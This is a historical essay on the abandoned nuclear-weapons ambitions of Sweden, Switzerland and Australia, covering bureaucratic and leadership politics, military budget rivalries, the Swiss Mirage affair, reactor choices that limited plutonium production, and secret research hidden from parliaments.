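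McMahon did not ratify the treaty, however, and Baxter found another route to a bomb. He had been promoting a uranium enrichment plant, with France as a possible partner. McMahon was more likely to approve it because it might make money, but in his private notes Baxter calculated how many bombs its uranium could supply. Australian specialists visited Pierrelatte, where France enriched uranium for its own weapons, three times between July 1971 and February 1972. They returned to Paris in November 1972 to finish a feasibility study.

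Labor won the election the following month. Its leader, Gough Whitlam, ratified the treaty in January 1973 and cancelled the reactor that McMahon had suspended. He removed Baxter and Titterton from government advisory committees. The enrichment project with France collapsed during a dispute over French nuclear tests in the Pacific.

### Departments or leaders

Walsh explains these events mainly as a contest between departments. The armed services and the atomic energy commission wanted nuclear weapons, while External Affairs and the Treasury opposed them. Each side used outside events and changes of prime minister to promote what it already wanted. Walsh also gives some weight to the leaders and to the belief that nuclear weapons would soon be ordinary equipment.

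Hymans gives most weight to leaders, especially their ideas about the nation. He uses the term "oppositional nationalism" for leaders who define their country against an enemy they fear and loathe and who also have great confidence in what their country can do alone. He expects these leaders to want their own bomb. Fearful leaders who lack that confidence will seek a stronger ally's protection, and confident leaders who don't fear an enemy will see no need for the weapon. The table applies his scheme to the Australian prime ministers.

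| Prime minister | Saw communist Asia as a mortal threat | Believed Australia could defend itself | Policy on the bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menzies and Holt, 1949–1967 | Yes | No | Sought protection from allies |
| Gorton, 1968–1971 | Yes | Yes | Tried to build the means to make one |
| McMahon, 1971–1972 | Yes | No | Suspended the reactor but did not ratify |
| Whitlam, 1972–1975 | No | Yes | Ratified the treaty |

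Walsh and Hymans disagree most directly about Menzies. Walsh argues that officers and officials repeatedly pushed a reluctant prime minister into asking for weapons. Hymans objects that Menzies dominated foreign policy and could refuse what he did not want. Hymans also rejects the historian Wayne Reynolds's earlier claim that "Menzies wanted the bomb". Events in 1957 and 1958 partly support both accounts. Menzies plainly disliked the question he put to Macmillan in January 1958, so lobbying best explains why he asked it. But Defence tried to revive the purchase four times between November 1957 and September 1958, and each attempt failed without his support.

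The late 1960s provide better evidence, because the prime minister changed while the departments' interests stayed much the same. The Prime Minister's Department helped to defeat a reactor under Holt, but its new head led the attack on the treaty under Gorton. Defence planners recommended signing the treaty, and a month later Bland opposed it. Within the atomic energy commission, Timbs and the scientists frustrated their chairman. A department's interests were therefore a poor guide to what its officials would do, which favours Hymans's explanation.

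Gorton's beliefs do not explain why he failed, though. He led the government for three years and had a cabinet majority against the treaty in 1969, yet he signed it and never chose a reactor. The resistance Walsh describes explains this better. Hymans also cites Gorton's 1957 speech as evidence of the identity that made him want the bomb. That would be circular on its own, but Hymans has other evidence, including Gorton's announcement, within a month of taking office, that Australia would send no more troops to Vietnam.

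Both theories would lead us to expect McMahon to stop the reactor, so his decision does not help us choose between them. He had run both of the departments that opposed the bomb, and he shared Menzies's traditional view of Australia's place in the world.

### Parliament, parties and elections

Parliament never voted on whether to acquire nuclear weapons. It did not have to approve the treaty either, because an Australian government can ratify treaties on its own authority. Whitlam ratified it before the newly elected parliament had met.

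There was some public debate, and much of the pressure came from people who wanted the bomb. In 1964 A. L. Burns, a political scientist, told a crowded seminar at the Australian National University that Britain or the United States should give Australia a stockpile of nuclear weapons. The main veterans' organisation and several Liberal backbenchers also wanted Australia to have the bomb. So did the Democratic Labor Party, which had split from Labor over communism. Its voters usually gave their second preferences to the coalition and helped keep it in office, so Gorton had an electoral reason to please them.

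The Labor Party, by contrast, proposed a nuclear-free zone in the Southern Hemisphere in the mid-1960s and later promised to ratify the treaty. But while the coalition governed, Labor could neither enact these policies nor block the reactor or the secret studies.

Hymans calls the effect of electoral politics on nuclear policy "at most indirect". That seems right for 1969. The election weakened Gorton and led to a reshuffle that put a treaty supporter in charge of External Affairs, but there is no sign that voters were punishing Gorton for his nuclear plans.

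The 1972 election mattered more, although the bomb was not the main issue then either. Labor benefited from a worsening economy, a tired government and opposition to the Vietnam War. But it also had a settled policy of ratifying the treaty. If McMahon had won, he might well have left the treaty unratified and let the enrichment study continue.

India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, and the Liberals returned to power the next year under Malcolm Fraser. Some Liberal leaders had talked of keeping a nuclear option, but Fraser's government continued to renounce nuclear weapons.

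## Armed services and the cost of nuclear weapons

Senior officers did more than anyone else to promote nuclear weapons in Sweden, Switzerland and Australia. In Sweden, many of them lost interest in the early 1960s, several years before the government gave the weapon up. One explanation is that if parliament will not raise the defence budget, every new weapon has to replace something else, and an officer who likes the idea of a bomb may turn against it when the money would come from his own ships or aircraft.

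### Sweden: the services fall out

In 1956 a planning group told the Swedish supreme commander that nuclear weapons should have the highest priority, because the effectiveness of the whole defence force depended on them. In 1957 the commander proposed that Sweden acquire them immediately. Each service could imagine having its own nuclear weapons. The head of the army asked how small a nuclear shell could be, and FOA answered that a 15-centimetre-calibre gun could fire one weighing 40 kilograms. Saab studied a ground-based missile for the army administration, and planners also considered nuclear torpedoes for submarines.

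This agreement broke down when officers began to think about who would pay. According to Jonter, the army and the navy expected the air force to get most of the nuclear money and feared losing later budget disputes. The air force also had doubts, because it was developing an expensive new fighter and a nuclear programme might force it to buy fewer of the planes or none.

The best evidence comes from the historian Wilhelm Agrell, who read the secret papers of the defence staff group that prepared the supreme commander's 1962 plan, ÖB 62. Gerner reviews his findings in *The Swedish Defense Doctrine in the Postwar Era*. In the spring of 1961 the air force's representative asked the group to "make clear which conventional arms could be acquired for the nuclear weapons money". He added that the head of the air force, Torsten Rapp, shared his scepticism about the bomb. On 1 October Rapp replaced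 Swedlund, the bomb's strongest military supporter, as supreme commander.

Agrell thinks the air force had little to gain from the bomb by then. Its costs were rising, it wanted to keep as much of its existing organisation as possible, and it would have no suitable aircraft to carry nuclear weapons. The last point is debatable because, although Saab had dropped its design for a nuclear bomber in 1957, the study group that reported in February 1962 thought engineers could easily adapt the Lansen.

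As a result, ÖB 62's recommendations did not match its analysis. The analysis still implied that only nuclear weapons could defend Sweden effectively, while the recommendations assumed that conventional arms would be enough. The document spent more than six pages on nuclear weapons, compared with just over two in the 1957 plan, but contained no request for them. The defence staff wanted proposals that all the services could support within reasonable economic limits, and a nuclear force would have exceeded those limits.

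### What a hundred Swedish weapons would cost

The February 1962 study group reached a different conclusion about what Sweden could afford. It made three estimates of the cost of a force of 100 tactical weapons, and military planners produced two more over the next three years. Jonter gives the totals.

| Year of estimate | Plan for 100 weapons | Cost (million kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 | Reactor built only for plutonium; attack aircraft | 1,115 |
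| 1962 | Civilian reactor at Marviken; missiles | 1,812 |
| 1962 | Civilian reactor at Marviken, with different fuel casing; aircraft, missiles and submarines | 1,988 |
| 1963 | Revised calculation, apparently including interest and repayments | 2,200 |
| 1965 | Reactor built only for plutonium | 1,950 |

Planners thought the 1963 total was higher than the 1965 total because it included interest and loan repayments, so the fall does not mean that the weapons had become cheaper.

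The 1962 group calculated that the programme would take 5 per cent of the defence budget if Sweden carried it out between 1965 and 1975, or 2.7 per cent if Sweden extended the work to 1980. If the 5 per cent refers to the most expensive plan, it implies a defence budget of about 4 billion kronor a year, with roughly 200 million going to nuclear weapons. The group concluded that Sweden could pay for this without significant cuts to other weapons.

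That conclusion depended on parliament granting the budgets that the supreme commander was about to propose. The average also doesn't show the likely effect on individual services. Armed forces spend much of their money on pay, training and equipment they already have, so 5 per cent of the total could take a much larger share of what was left for new weapons. Much of the money for new weapons already had a purpose. According to the Commission on Neutrality Policy's *Had there been a war* (1994), a Swedish government inquiry, the defence decision of 1958 shaped the forces' structure and equipment well into the 1970s.

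Cole argues that Sweden could not afford a welfare state, strong conventional forces and nuclear weapons at the same time. The argument is more convincing about Swedish politics than about the Swedish economy, because it is hard to reconcile economically with a figure of 5 per cent of defence spending for nuclear weapons. The Social Democrats would not cut welfare to pay for the bomb, so the money had to come from conventional forces, whose commanders did not want to give it up.

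### The supreme commander leaves it to the politicians

In his 1965 defence report, Rapp described the nuclear decision as a political matter and asked only for money to continue research. Eight years earlier, his predecessor had wanted Sweden to acquire the weapons immediately.

Leaving the question to politicians probably suited Rapp. He did not have to tell any service what it would lose, and if ministers later decided they wanted the bomb, he could ask them for extra money. But the officers had not turned against nuclear weapons, and they still wanted preparations that would have cost about a fortieth of the estimated price of the whole force.

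By the time the government refused to pay for these preparations, the military was no longer united in demanding the weapon itself. A defence committee appointed in 1965 later recommended that Sweden not acquire nuclear weapons, and its work led to the parliamentary decision of 1968.

### Switzerland: two ways to defend a small country

Swiss officers argued less about which service would get the money than about doctrine, an army's general plan for fighting a war. Supporters of mobile defence wanted to copy the American approach, using fast-moving ground forces and a powerful air force to attack an invader. Supporters of area defence wanted troops to hold prepared positions, and said that Switzerland should first work out an overall plan suited to its own needs and means.

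*Aktuell seit über 50 Jahren*, a history published by the Swiss federal archives, describes how the argument between supporters of mobile defence and area defence sharpened in the later 1950s, after the great powers introduced tactical nuclear weapons. Supporters of mobile defence thought Switzerland had to follow the international arms race on a small scale, which meant modern aircraft and, for many officers, nuclear bombs. Area defence needed both much less. The national defence commission, the army's senior advisory body, chose mobile defence in 1955, and parliament later endorsed that choice by approving a reorganisation of the army.

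In November 1957 Etienne Primault, who commanded the air force, told the commission that Switzerland could use atomic bombs on enemy territory if it had an aircraft that could carry them to Moscow, like the French Mirage. The following summer the commission decided that the air force should concentrate on intercepting enemy aircraft and attacking distant ground targets outside Switzerland, roles that required an expensive foreign aircraft.

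### The 1963 production study

The unsigned study of November 1963, *Possibilities of an own manufacture of nuclear weapons*, laid the theoretical basis for a Swiss bomb. Thirteen days later Eugen Studer, the head of planning on the general staff, estimated the cost. According to Stussi-Lauterburg, Studer's estimates were 720 million francs over 35 years for enriched-uranium weapons, including 20 million for initial research, and 2,100 million over 27 years for plutonium weapons.

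The uranium programme would therefore have cost only about 21 million francs a year. That figure was highly uncertain, because the planners still needed money to find out whether Switzerland had usable uranium and to settle questions about the enrichment centrifuges. They also had to work out how to test a bomb in a small, crowded country. In April 1964 Studer signed a paper proposing explosions in underground caverns, at a site where the army could close off everything within two or three kilometres.

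In May 1964, Swiss planners wanted 50 bombs for the Mirage. A 1968 plan called for 400 warheads within fifteen years, for aircraft, existing missile launchers and a guided missile that Switzerland had not yet bought. The plan would have cost 100 to 175 million francs a year, or 1.5 to 2.6 billion in total.

### The Mirage affair

The Federal Council had never been enthusiastic about the Mirage. Minutes published by Dodis, a database of Swiss diplomatic documents, show that Hans-Peter Tschudi voted for it "with the greatest misgivings and the greatest reluctance". Another minister, Jean Bourgknecht, said he was in no position to contradict the military department's technical experts. In April 1961 the government asked parliament for 871 million francs to buy 100 Mirages, including 514.9 million for the aircraft and 231.4 million for accessories and spare parts. Parliament approved the request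 in June with hardly any opposition.

Costs began to rise almost immediately. Officials meeting in Paris on 20 July expected to exceed the budget by 40 to 50 million francs and to receive the aircraft up to a year late. The commercial director of the procurement office said he had almost felt obliged to advise his chief not to sign the contract. The Swiss kept asking for changes to the French design, and they chose an American electronics system, TARAN, that still had many unsolved problems. Two offices shared responsibility for the purchase, with no clear division of duties.

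By December the military department expected an overrun of nearly 100 million francs. The Federal Council reluctantly let the department combine three of the four sums parliament had approved separately, so it could keep signing contracts. The council did not ask parliament for more money until 24 April 1964, when it requested another 576 million francs, two-thirds of the original price.

Members of parliament felt the government had deceived them. In June both chambers postponed a decision on the money and set up the first parliamentary inquiry of its kind in modern Swiss history. Le Temps' *Du Mirage au Gripen* (2014) recounts that Paul Chaudet, the minister responsible for the army, asked to be allowed to continue his work in the name of progress, but he did not persuade parliament.

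Kurt Furgler, a member of the National Council, chaired the inquiry. Its members questioned ministers, officers and officials in hearings modelled on those of the American Congress. The government ordered its employees to answer but at first refused to hand over cabinet minutes. After the members protested, it gave them extracts with the speakers' names removed.

The inquiry reported on 1 September that the original cost calculations had been poor and that the 1961 request had misled parliament. It found that officers had pursued technical perfection and changed the aircraft on their own authority while it was still being developed, and that combining the three credits had been unlawful. It also questioned whether the air force should be planning to attack distant ground targets at all. That mission had been one of the main arguments for the Mirage.

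Parliament accepted the inquiry's proposal to cut the order from 100 aircraft to 57. A motion to cancel the whole purchase failed, probably because Switzerland would have been left with 800 million francs' worth of scrap. In October the government suspended Primault, and at almost the same time Annasohn announced his resignation as chief of the general staff. Chaudet held on until November 1966, when his party's members of parliament withdrew their confidence in him.

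### How the affair damaged the nuclear planners

The general staff asked for nuclear research money at a bad time. On the same day that the government asked parliament for the extra 576 million francs for the Mirage, Annasohn asked Chaudet for 20 million over three years to look for uranium and study centrifuges, weapon design and testing. On 5 June the cabinet agreed to only one expert. The inquiry that a parliamentary committee had demanded two weeks earlier had not yet met, so its findings cannot explain the refusal. But ministers already knew that the Mirage overrun alone equalled four-fifths of the 720 million francs estimated for the whole uranium programme, and they had little reason to trust another military estimate.

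The cabinet told two departments to prepare the documents for a decision over about three years, rather than ending the project outright. But Annasohn and Chaudet, who had asked for the research money, eventually lost their posts, and so did Primault. In 1967 the general staff wanted a nuclear working group that would grow from 15 to 52 full-time members. The new military minister, Nello Celio, allowed two or three people. He became finance minister in July 1968, and the next year his new department kept 1.5 million francs for uranium centrifuges out of the budget. It could find and stop such requests easily because the Federal Council had required in 1958 that money for nuclear arms appear separately in the budget.

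Parliament also gained lasting powers through a 1966 law that gave its committees more access to officials and files, created a documentation service for members, and allowed formal inquiries into events of great importance in the federal administration. The inquiry had also called for a single head of arms procurement, and the holder of that post later helped steer the secret nuclear committee away from practical weapons questions.

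Besides the affair, the Swiss program faced shortages of uranium, money and qualified scientists and lacked the necessary technology, according to the Swiss National Museum. But these difficulties existed before 1964 and had not stopped the general staff from making its most detailed plans in the six months before the affair.

### Australia: agreement before the bill arrived

In February 1958 all three Australian service chiefs supported trying to buy nuclear weapons from Britain. The budget explanation would predict this. The purchase never got far enough for the cabinet to have to decide which service would pay for it, so the army and navy could support the air force without giving anything up.

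The Australian case is still a weak test. In 1958 Swedish and Swiss officers mostly wanted nuclear weapons too, so the Australian chiefs may have agreed because the weapons seemed to be becoming standard, rather than because they hadn't had to pay for them. Some Australians also saw the bomb as a way to get more value from expensive aircraft. Cost divides the services only when they think nuclear weapons will take money from their other equipment, rather than make that equipment worth having.

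### Budgets or American doctrine?

Among the reasons Swedish military support for the bomb collapsed, Jonter puts the change in American strategy first and rivalry between the services second. In a 1972 dissertation that Gerner discusses, J. H. Garris also cited the new American emphasis on limited, non-nuclear war, along with growing opposition in Sweden. On this view, the bomb first lost its military value, and officers then considered what else the money could buy.

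Agrell argues that the military stopped giving priority to the bomb in 1961 and 1962, and only afterwards changed its view of the threat. The dates support this. Kennedy had been president for only a few months when the air force asked what else it could buy with the money, and the threat analysis in ÖB 62 still pointed towards nuclear weapons. Agrell also cites the researcher Håkan Wiberg's idea that armed forces tend to describe whatever threat best suits the organisation they already have. If so, the officers may have later referred to limited war to justify a choice they had already made for other reasons.

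Switzerland provides some support for Agrell's order of events. Swiss planners were still asking for nuclear bombs in May 1964, more than three years after Kennedy took office, so the new American thinking had not turned them against the weapon. A month later, the cabinet refused them most of the research money. Two years after that, in June 1966, it adopted a more static form of defence that relied less on tanks and aircraft, partly to save money.

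Gerner accepts Agrell's dates but thinks he underrates party politics. The Social Democrats had already postponed the decision, and one of them, the later prime minister Olof Palme, had argued in 1958 that Sweden should keep the option open mainly to push the great powers towards a treaty. Senior officers could see that they were unlikely to get the bomb, so they had good reason to defend their aircraft instead. Gerner calls the case for the bomb in ÖB 62 "an orderly retreat".

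Rivalry among the Swedish services was probably both a cause and a consequence of the bomb's declining prospects. Political delay made it risky to plan around nuclear weapons, and competition for money then weakened the military campaign for them. Jonter leaves rivalry out of his final list of reasons Sweden gave up the bomb, which seems fair, since the officers still wanted to keep the option open in 1965.

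## Reactor choices that closed the route to plutonium

In December 1945 Gustaf Ljunggren, the head of FOA's chemistry department, suggested that Sweden build reactors for energy and get plutonium as a by-product. The United States had done the reverse, building reactors to make plutonium for bombs before turning to civilian uses. Swedish planners mostly followed Ljunggren's idea for almost twenty years because it made a bomb look much cheaper. But it also meant that power companies and engineers could remove the weapons option by choosing a different reactor, without parliament ever having to vote on the bomb.

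### From shale to plutonium

The plan started with Swedish uranium, because planners in the early 1950s thought they had no chance of importing any. Shale in central Sweden contains a lot of uranium at low concentrations. AB Atomenergi (AE) opened a pilot extraction plant at Kvarntorp in 1953, and in 1957 decided to build a much larger one at Ranstad, with a capacity of 120 tons a year.

The next requirement was heavy water. A reactor of this kind needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down so that they split more uranium atoms. Ordinary water absorbs too many neutrons for natural uranium to sustain a chain reaction, but heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, absorbs far fewer. In 1948 FOA had planned to use graphite. By 1953 Sigvard Eklund, AE's head of research, preferred heavy water because the reactor would need less uranium. Norway sold it for 1 million kronor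 a ton, and making it in Sweden would have cost about 50 percent more.

AE would then load natural uranium into the reactor and take it out early. If the fuel stays in too long, some of the plutonium-239 in it absorbs another neutron and becomes plutonium-240, which can set off a bomb too soon. In 1957 FOA wanted plutonium with no more than 2 per cent plutonium-240. By contrast, an electricity company wants to leave its fuel in as long as possible to get the most heat from it. A reactor serving both purposes would therefore need frequent fuel changes, preferably while it was running. Finally, a reprocessing plant would separate the plutonium, and FOA would turn it into metal and build the weapon.

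FOA and AE had divided this work in their agreement of 28 December 1949. AE, which was four-sevenths owned by the state and the rest by 24 companies, took responsibility for every step needed to produce separated plutonium. The two organisations promised "close and confidential" collaboration and agreed to carry out paid research for each other. In a serious military situation, AE would make its resources available to FOA. Most of FOA's nuclear physicists moved to AE in July 1950.

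AE and FOA worked together less closely than their agreement suggests. Jonter's *Nuclear weapons research in Sweden*, which draws on AE's archives, describes how FOA proposed in April 1955 that the two coordinate their plutonium chemistry, an idea AE did not welcome. Neither side knew how far the other had got, and chemists from both later claimed to have separated Sweden's first plutonium. Most of AE's staff were engineers who wanted to produce electricity and heat. They did the studies FOA asked for but little more, and the agreement did not let FOA decide which reactors AE built.

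### How much plutonium Ågesta could have made

Sweden's first nuclear power station opened in July 1963 at Ågesta, south of Stockholm. It ran on natural uranium and heavy water, and its thermal power, the total heat it produced, was 65 megawatts. Most of that heated the suburb of Farsta, and 10 megawatts went to making electricity. A simple formula gives a rough idea of how much plutonium such a reactor could produce:

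Plutonium per year (grams) = thermal power (megawatts) × days at full power × 0.9

The last number is how many grams of plutonium form per megawatt-day of heat. It fits FOA's 1954 estimate that a 170-megawatt reactor would make 55 kilograms a year, which is 0.89 grams per megawatt-day if the reactor ran every day.

If Ågesta ran at full power for 300 days a year, it would make 65 × 300 × 0.9 grams of plutonium, or about 17.6 kilograms. The supreme commander's working party made a similar estimate in May 1961, that Ågesta could supply 18 to 20 kilograms a year if operators changed the fuel twice as often as usual.

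At FOA's figure of 6 kilograms per weapon, 17.6 kilograms a year is enough for almost three weapons. A force of 100 weapons needs 600 kilograms, which Ågesta would have taken about 34 years to produce. The working party expected only two weapons a year, and at that rate 100 weapons would have taken 50 years. To make 600 kilograms in ten years, Sweden would have needed about 220 megawatts of thermal power, more than three times what Ågesta had.

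These figures assume favorable conditions for Ågesta, with no plutonium lost in reprocessing and the reactor running for most of the year. But Ågesta had no equipment for changing fuel while it was running, so every extra change meant a shutdown. In 1958 AE estimated that a reactor making 40 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium a year would use 60 to 70 tons of uranium. At that rate, Ågesta would have needed 26 to 31 tons a year, about one and a half times the 18.5 tons of fuel AE made for it.

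By the same estimate, the whole force would have required 900 to 1,050 tons of uranium. Ranstad produced about 213 tons in total, enough for a little over twenty weapons.

### Cheap American fuel

*Sverige, USA och kärnenergin* (Jonter 1999), a study of relations between Sweden and the United States, finds that the main American aim until 1953 was to stop Sweden acquiring materials, knowledge and equipment that it could use for weapons. The United States then offered help with conditions attached. In January 1956 Sweden signed an agreement that let it buy enriched uranium and heavy water for research. Sweden promised not to use them for weapons, and American officials could inspect its facilities to check.

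At the end of the 1950s the United States also cut its uranium prices sharply. A Swedish government advisory body found in 1959 that domestic uranium would cost 70 per cent more than imports. Its members from private industry wanted to import the fuel and accept foreign inspection, but the majority still recommended building Ranstad to make Sweden self-sufficient in energy. So for some years the state was willing to pay extra for independence, though it gave civilian reasons.

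Private companies were less willing. In 1965, the year Ranstad was finished, a private consortium ordered a 400-megawatt light-water reactor for Oskarshamn. Light-water reactors were by then reliable and cheaper to run. They can produce plutonium too, but weapons-grade plutonium is harder to get from their used fuel, and the American condition prohibited using the fuel for weapons. In 1966 the United States guaranteed Sweden enough uranium for its first six power reactors, with deliveries until 1996.

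It is not certain that the Americans lowered the price of enriched uranium to stop a Swedish bomb. Jan Rydberg, the FOA chemist, asked Glenn Seaborg, the head of the American Atomic Energy Commission, about this in January 1963. Seaborg denied any political motive. He said he found it hard to understand why Sweden wanted natural uranium when the enriched kind was so cheap, and asked whether it was planning to build nuclear weapons. Jonter left the question of motive open in 2001, but wrote in his 2019 article that the United States cut the price to limit the spread of weapons. Seaborg's denial is weak evidence, since he would probably have said the same either way. Cheap fuel also helped American companies sell reactors, so the policy could have served both purposes.

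Heavy water caused a similar problem. In 1961 Sweden abandoned its pilot plant for making heavy water and relied on imports from Norway and the United States. Ågesta had 26 tons of American heavy water, which AE had bought without specific restrictions, but using it to make weapons material would have broken the 1956 agreement. The working party that hoped to use Ågesta therefore assumed that Sweden would first have to replace the American water with heavy water that was not subject to inspection.

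### Marviken

Ågesta was too small for the planned force, so the 1962 military study group preferred the next reactor, Marviken, near Norrköping. AE and the state power company, Vattenfall, had agreed in 1957 to build it together. The original design looked promising for weapons because operators could change the fuel while the reactor was running. AE wanted this feature for civilian reasons, to get more energy from the fuel and reduce costs.

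Marviken was supposed to open in 1963. But oil became cheaper in the early 1960s, so Sweden needed the electricity less urgently, and the engineers used the extra time to redesign the reactor. They replaced the pressurised design with one that boiled the heavy water directly, which avoided expensive heat exchangers. They also wanted to superheat the steam, heating it well above boiling point inside the reactor, to get more power from it.

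Superheating was risky with natural uranium, the fuel parliament had chosen for the reactor. The engineers thought it would be safe with enriched uranium and a special fuel casing, and enriched fuel was also becoming cheaper. Soon after the 1962 study, defence officials noted that Marviken would probably start with enriched uranium, mainly for financial reasons, and that American inspection would then rule out weapons work. They considered switching to natural uranium later, but that would have been slow, expensive and almost impossible to hide.

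In 1964 AE ordered 40 tons of enriched uranium from Britain. The 180 tons of heavy water came from the United States, so changing the fuel alone would not have freed the reactor from foreign conditions.

Marviken also failed as a power station. The historian Per Högselius told the magazine Universitetsläraren that it was one of the "absolute worst failures in Swedish industrial history". Vattenfall recommended giving up superheating in 1964, but AE had already bought expensive equipment for it. By 1969, studies from several countries had found that superheating brought only small improvements, and engineers had decided that the system at Marviken was unsafe. Removing it would have cost 40 million kronor and taken a couple of years. The project ended in May 1970, before the reactor had run.

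### How far Sweden was from a bomb

The table compares the plan with what Sweden actually had in 1968.

| Requirement | Position in 1968 |
|---|---|
| Uranium | Ranstad in operation, but never the large producer AE had planned |
| Heavy water free of inspection | About 50 tons in the early 1960s, with another 50 needed |
| Reactor | Ågesta too small and partly dependent on American heavy water; Marviken unfinished |
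| Reprocessing plant | Land bought at Sannäs on the west coast, but no plant |
| Weapons-grade plutonium | None; FOA used about 0.7 kilograms of lower-grade plutonium in all its research |
| Means of delivery | Suitable Swedish aircraft, but not yet adapted |

The missing reprocessing plant was probably the most serious gap. AE had wanted one for civilian use, but found that it would have to be very large to pay for itself and could not open before the 1970s. Foreign plants were also beginning to offer reprocessing, so Swedish power companies no longer needed their own.

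According to Jonter, Sweden was much further from a weapon than some popular accounts claim. The journalist Christer Larsson claimed in a 1985 series in the magazine Ny Teknik that by 1965 Sweden could have produced its first weapon within six months of parliament's approval. He based the series on formerly secret documents and hundreds of interviews. Jonter rejects his claim because Sweden still had to build the reprocessing plant and obtain uranium and heavy water free of inspection. In 1961 planners had expected the plant alone to take four years.

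Jonter agrees that Swedish scientists could have made a first device if someone had given them enough weapons-grade plutonium. Sweden was close in that sense, which may explain why the claim has lasted. An article reposted on the website Societas quotes Jonter as saying, "We had everything except the reprocessing facility and the weapons carrier system." But without a reprocessing plant, a country cannot extract plutonium from its used fuel in quantity.

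Jonter's own estimate may also be too short. His 2001 report argues that Sweden had an "advanced" capability by the mid-1960s and could probably have produced a first weapon within two years. The category comes from Stephen Meyer, who reserves it for states with an enrichment plant, or with both a plutonium-producing reactor and a way to reprocess its fuel. Sweden arguably qualified because it had a small experimental separation plant at Studsvik, but this was much smaller than the industrial plant the planned force required. The Swedish military's 1965 estimate of five and a half years seems more realistic.

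### Switzerland and the accident at Lucens

Swiss engineers also began with heavy water. A group of Swiss companies built an experimental reactor in a cavern near Lucens, in the canton of Vaud, hoping to develop a national design that they could sell. It used heavy water as its moderator and carbon dioxide as its coolant. On 21 January 1969, as operators were starting it up, corrosion blocked the flow of gas around part of the fuel, which overheated and melted. Nobody was injured, but radioactive material escaped into the cavern and the reactor never ran again.

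The accident at Lucens probably does not explain why Switzerland signed the NPT ten months later, because Swiss electricity companies had already chosen light water. One of them ordered an American-designed reactor for Beznau in 1965, and it began producing power in the same year as the accident. Lucens was also small, with a thermal power of about 30 megawatts. By the formula used for Ågesta, it could have made about 8 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for one weapon.

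The Lucens accident mattered even less to Swiss military planners, who already preferred enriched uranium to plutonium. It ended Switzerland's hopes of designing its own power reactors, but the country's weapons plans had stalled almost five years earlier.

### Whether the reactors caused restraint

The order of events in Sweden makes it harder to separate cause from effect. American fuel became cheap at the end of the 1950s, when the government was still keeping the weapons option open and many officers wanted the bomb, so the Americans were not cutting prices in response to a loss of Swedish interest. But Erlander had told Undén of his doubts about the bomb by 1961, before AE ordered enriched fuel for Marviken and before the order for a light-water reactor at Oskarshamn.

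A government that wanted the bomb could have overcome these obstacles, for example by building a separate reactor for plutonium, which the cheapest of the 1962 plans was based on. The state was sometimes willing to pay well above the market price for nuclear independence, as its decision to build Ranstad shows, but it did not do the same for the weapon.

The reactor choices still mattered. Ministers could keep the weapons option open at little extra cost only while the civilian programme was going to supply uranium, reactors and reprocessing. Once the power companies wanted something else, the military had to ask openly for separate funding, which the government refused in 1966.

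The commercial choices probably removed an option that a hesitant government had kept because it was cheap, rather than stopping a government determined to build the bomb. Something similar happened in Australia, where engineers comparing bids for Jervis Bay on cost preferred a reactor poorly suited to weapons. If Sweden had built a separate plutonium reactor in the 1950s, as AE advised in January 1958, cheap American fuel would not have made it obsolete, and ministers would have had to decide openly whether to close it.

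## What parliaments and voters were not told

Parliaments and voters can stop only work that they know about and that needs their approval. In Sweden, Switzerland and Australia, much of the work on nuclear weapons was secret, and some of it needed no approval from outside the government. A sceptic could argue that parliaments restrained very little, because they never knew about most of the work.

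The strength of this objection depends on how far the work had gone. None of the three countries began making weapons, so the secrecy concerned research and early industrial preparation. Research here means calculations, laboratory experiments and cost studies, and industrial preparation means obtaining the uranium, heavy water, reactors and separation plants that a weapons programme needs.

### Sweden before 1954

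On 17 August 1945, the Swedish supreme commander asked the government for 1.625 million kronor for research. His representative asked FOA about the atomic bomb the same day. Jonter found that the funding application did not mention nuclear weapons and said only that the money should not be tied to any particular subject. Parliament approved it. FOA's secret application for 1946–47 called the bomb an urgent research task, and parliament approved that money too. By the summer of 1946, 27 researchers in FOA's physics department and another 27 outside FOA were working on nuclear weapons.

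Most members of parliament approved money for weapons research without knowing much about it. But ministers had not decided to build the bomb, so they were not hiding such a decision.

In 1953, AE's Sigvard Eklund studied what it would take to make three to five bombs a year and put the initial investment at 378 million kronor. Only eight people commented on his study because of its "highly secret nature", including the physicist Torsten Gustafson, an old friend of Erlander's.

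Ordinary budget limits restrained the work even while it was secret, without anyone in parliament having to oppose the bomb. For 1952–53, FOA wanted 2.4 million kronor more for research and got 500,000 because, the government said, its finances were strained. The physics department expected to do only very small-scale basic research on bomb design.

### What FOA did under the protection label

When parliament approved protection research in July 1958, the government had assured it that work aimed directly at designing a weapon would need another vote. In September 1959 FOA asked AE to study how Sweden could make weapons-grade plutonium using Swedish uranium and heavy water free of foreign inspection, and what it would cost.

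AE kept working on this after 5 May 1960, when the government's instruction to FOA banned technical and economic research for manufacture. That summer AE finished a study with precise figures, "Swedish plutonium factory during the 1960s". FOA also gave Saab the outer dimensions of a 50-kiloton weapon, which Saab used in its missile study.

Jonter accepts that protection research had to include some weapon design, since nobody can plan a defence against a bomb without knowing how it works. He finds the economic studies harder to justify, because the running costs of a plutonium factory are of no use in designing a shelter.

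The ban had a possible loophole. The government had addressed its instruction to FOA, so the supreme commander could argue that it did not bind him. He could order a study of Swedish nuclear weapons and ask FOA for help, and FOA's researchers would then be working for him rather than doing protection research. Jonter thinks that if this was the reasoning, the limits meant little in practice. Jonter also thinks the defence minister, Sven Andersson, must have known what was happening.

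After the government dropped the ban in 1962, FOA produced plutonium metal about a gram at a time and designed a miniature neutron source. It listed this work in a grant application under the heading "nuclear explosive devices". Cole concludes that Swedish research gave the country the knowledge to build sophisticated nuclear weapons even without testing them.

In January 1963, Glenn Seaborg, the American atomic energy chief, asked FOA's Jan Rydberg about Swedish weapons plans. Rydberg replied fairly frankly that Sweden had no weapons programme, but that the protection research was producing knowledge that would be useful if it decided to acquire nuclear weapons.

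Members of parliament could also have learned much of this, because their standing committee on defence had the right to see secret information about nuclear weapons. According to Jonter, most members never looked into the matter. Only a few can therefore have had real knowledge of the research.

### The 1985 disclosures and the inquiry

*History of the Swedish Atom Bomb* (Larsson, 1985) revealed the work to the public on 25 April 1985. Larsson had spent a year on the story, which the magazine Ny Teknik presented as unknown to parliament and the Swedish people. The magazine said only a handful of technicians, officers and politicians close to Erlander had known. It thanked FOA and the defence staff for their openness, but complained that Olof Palme, by then prime minister, had been less helpful.

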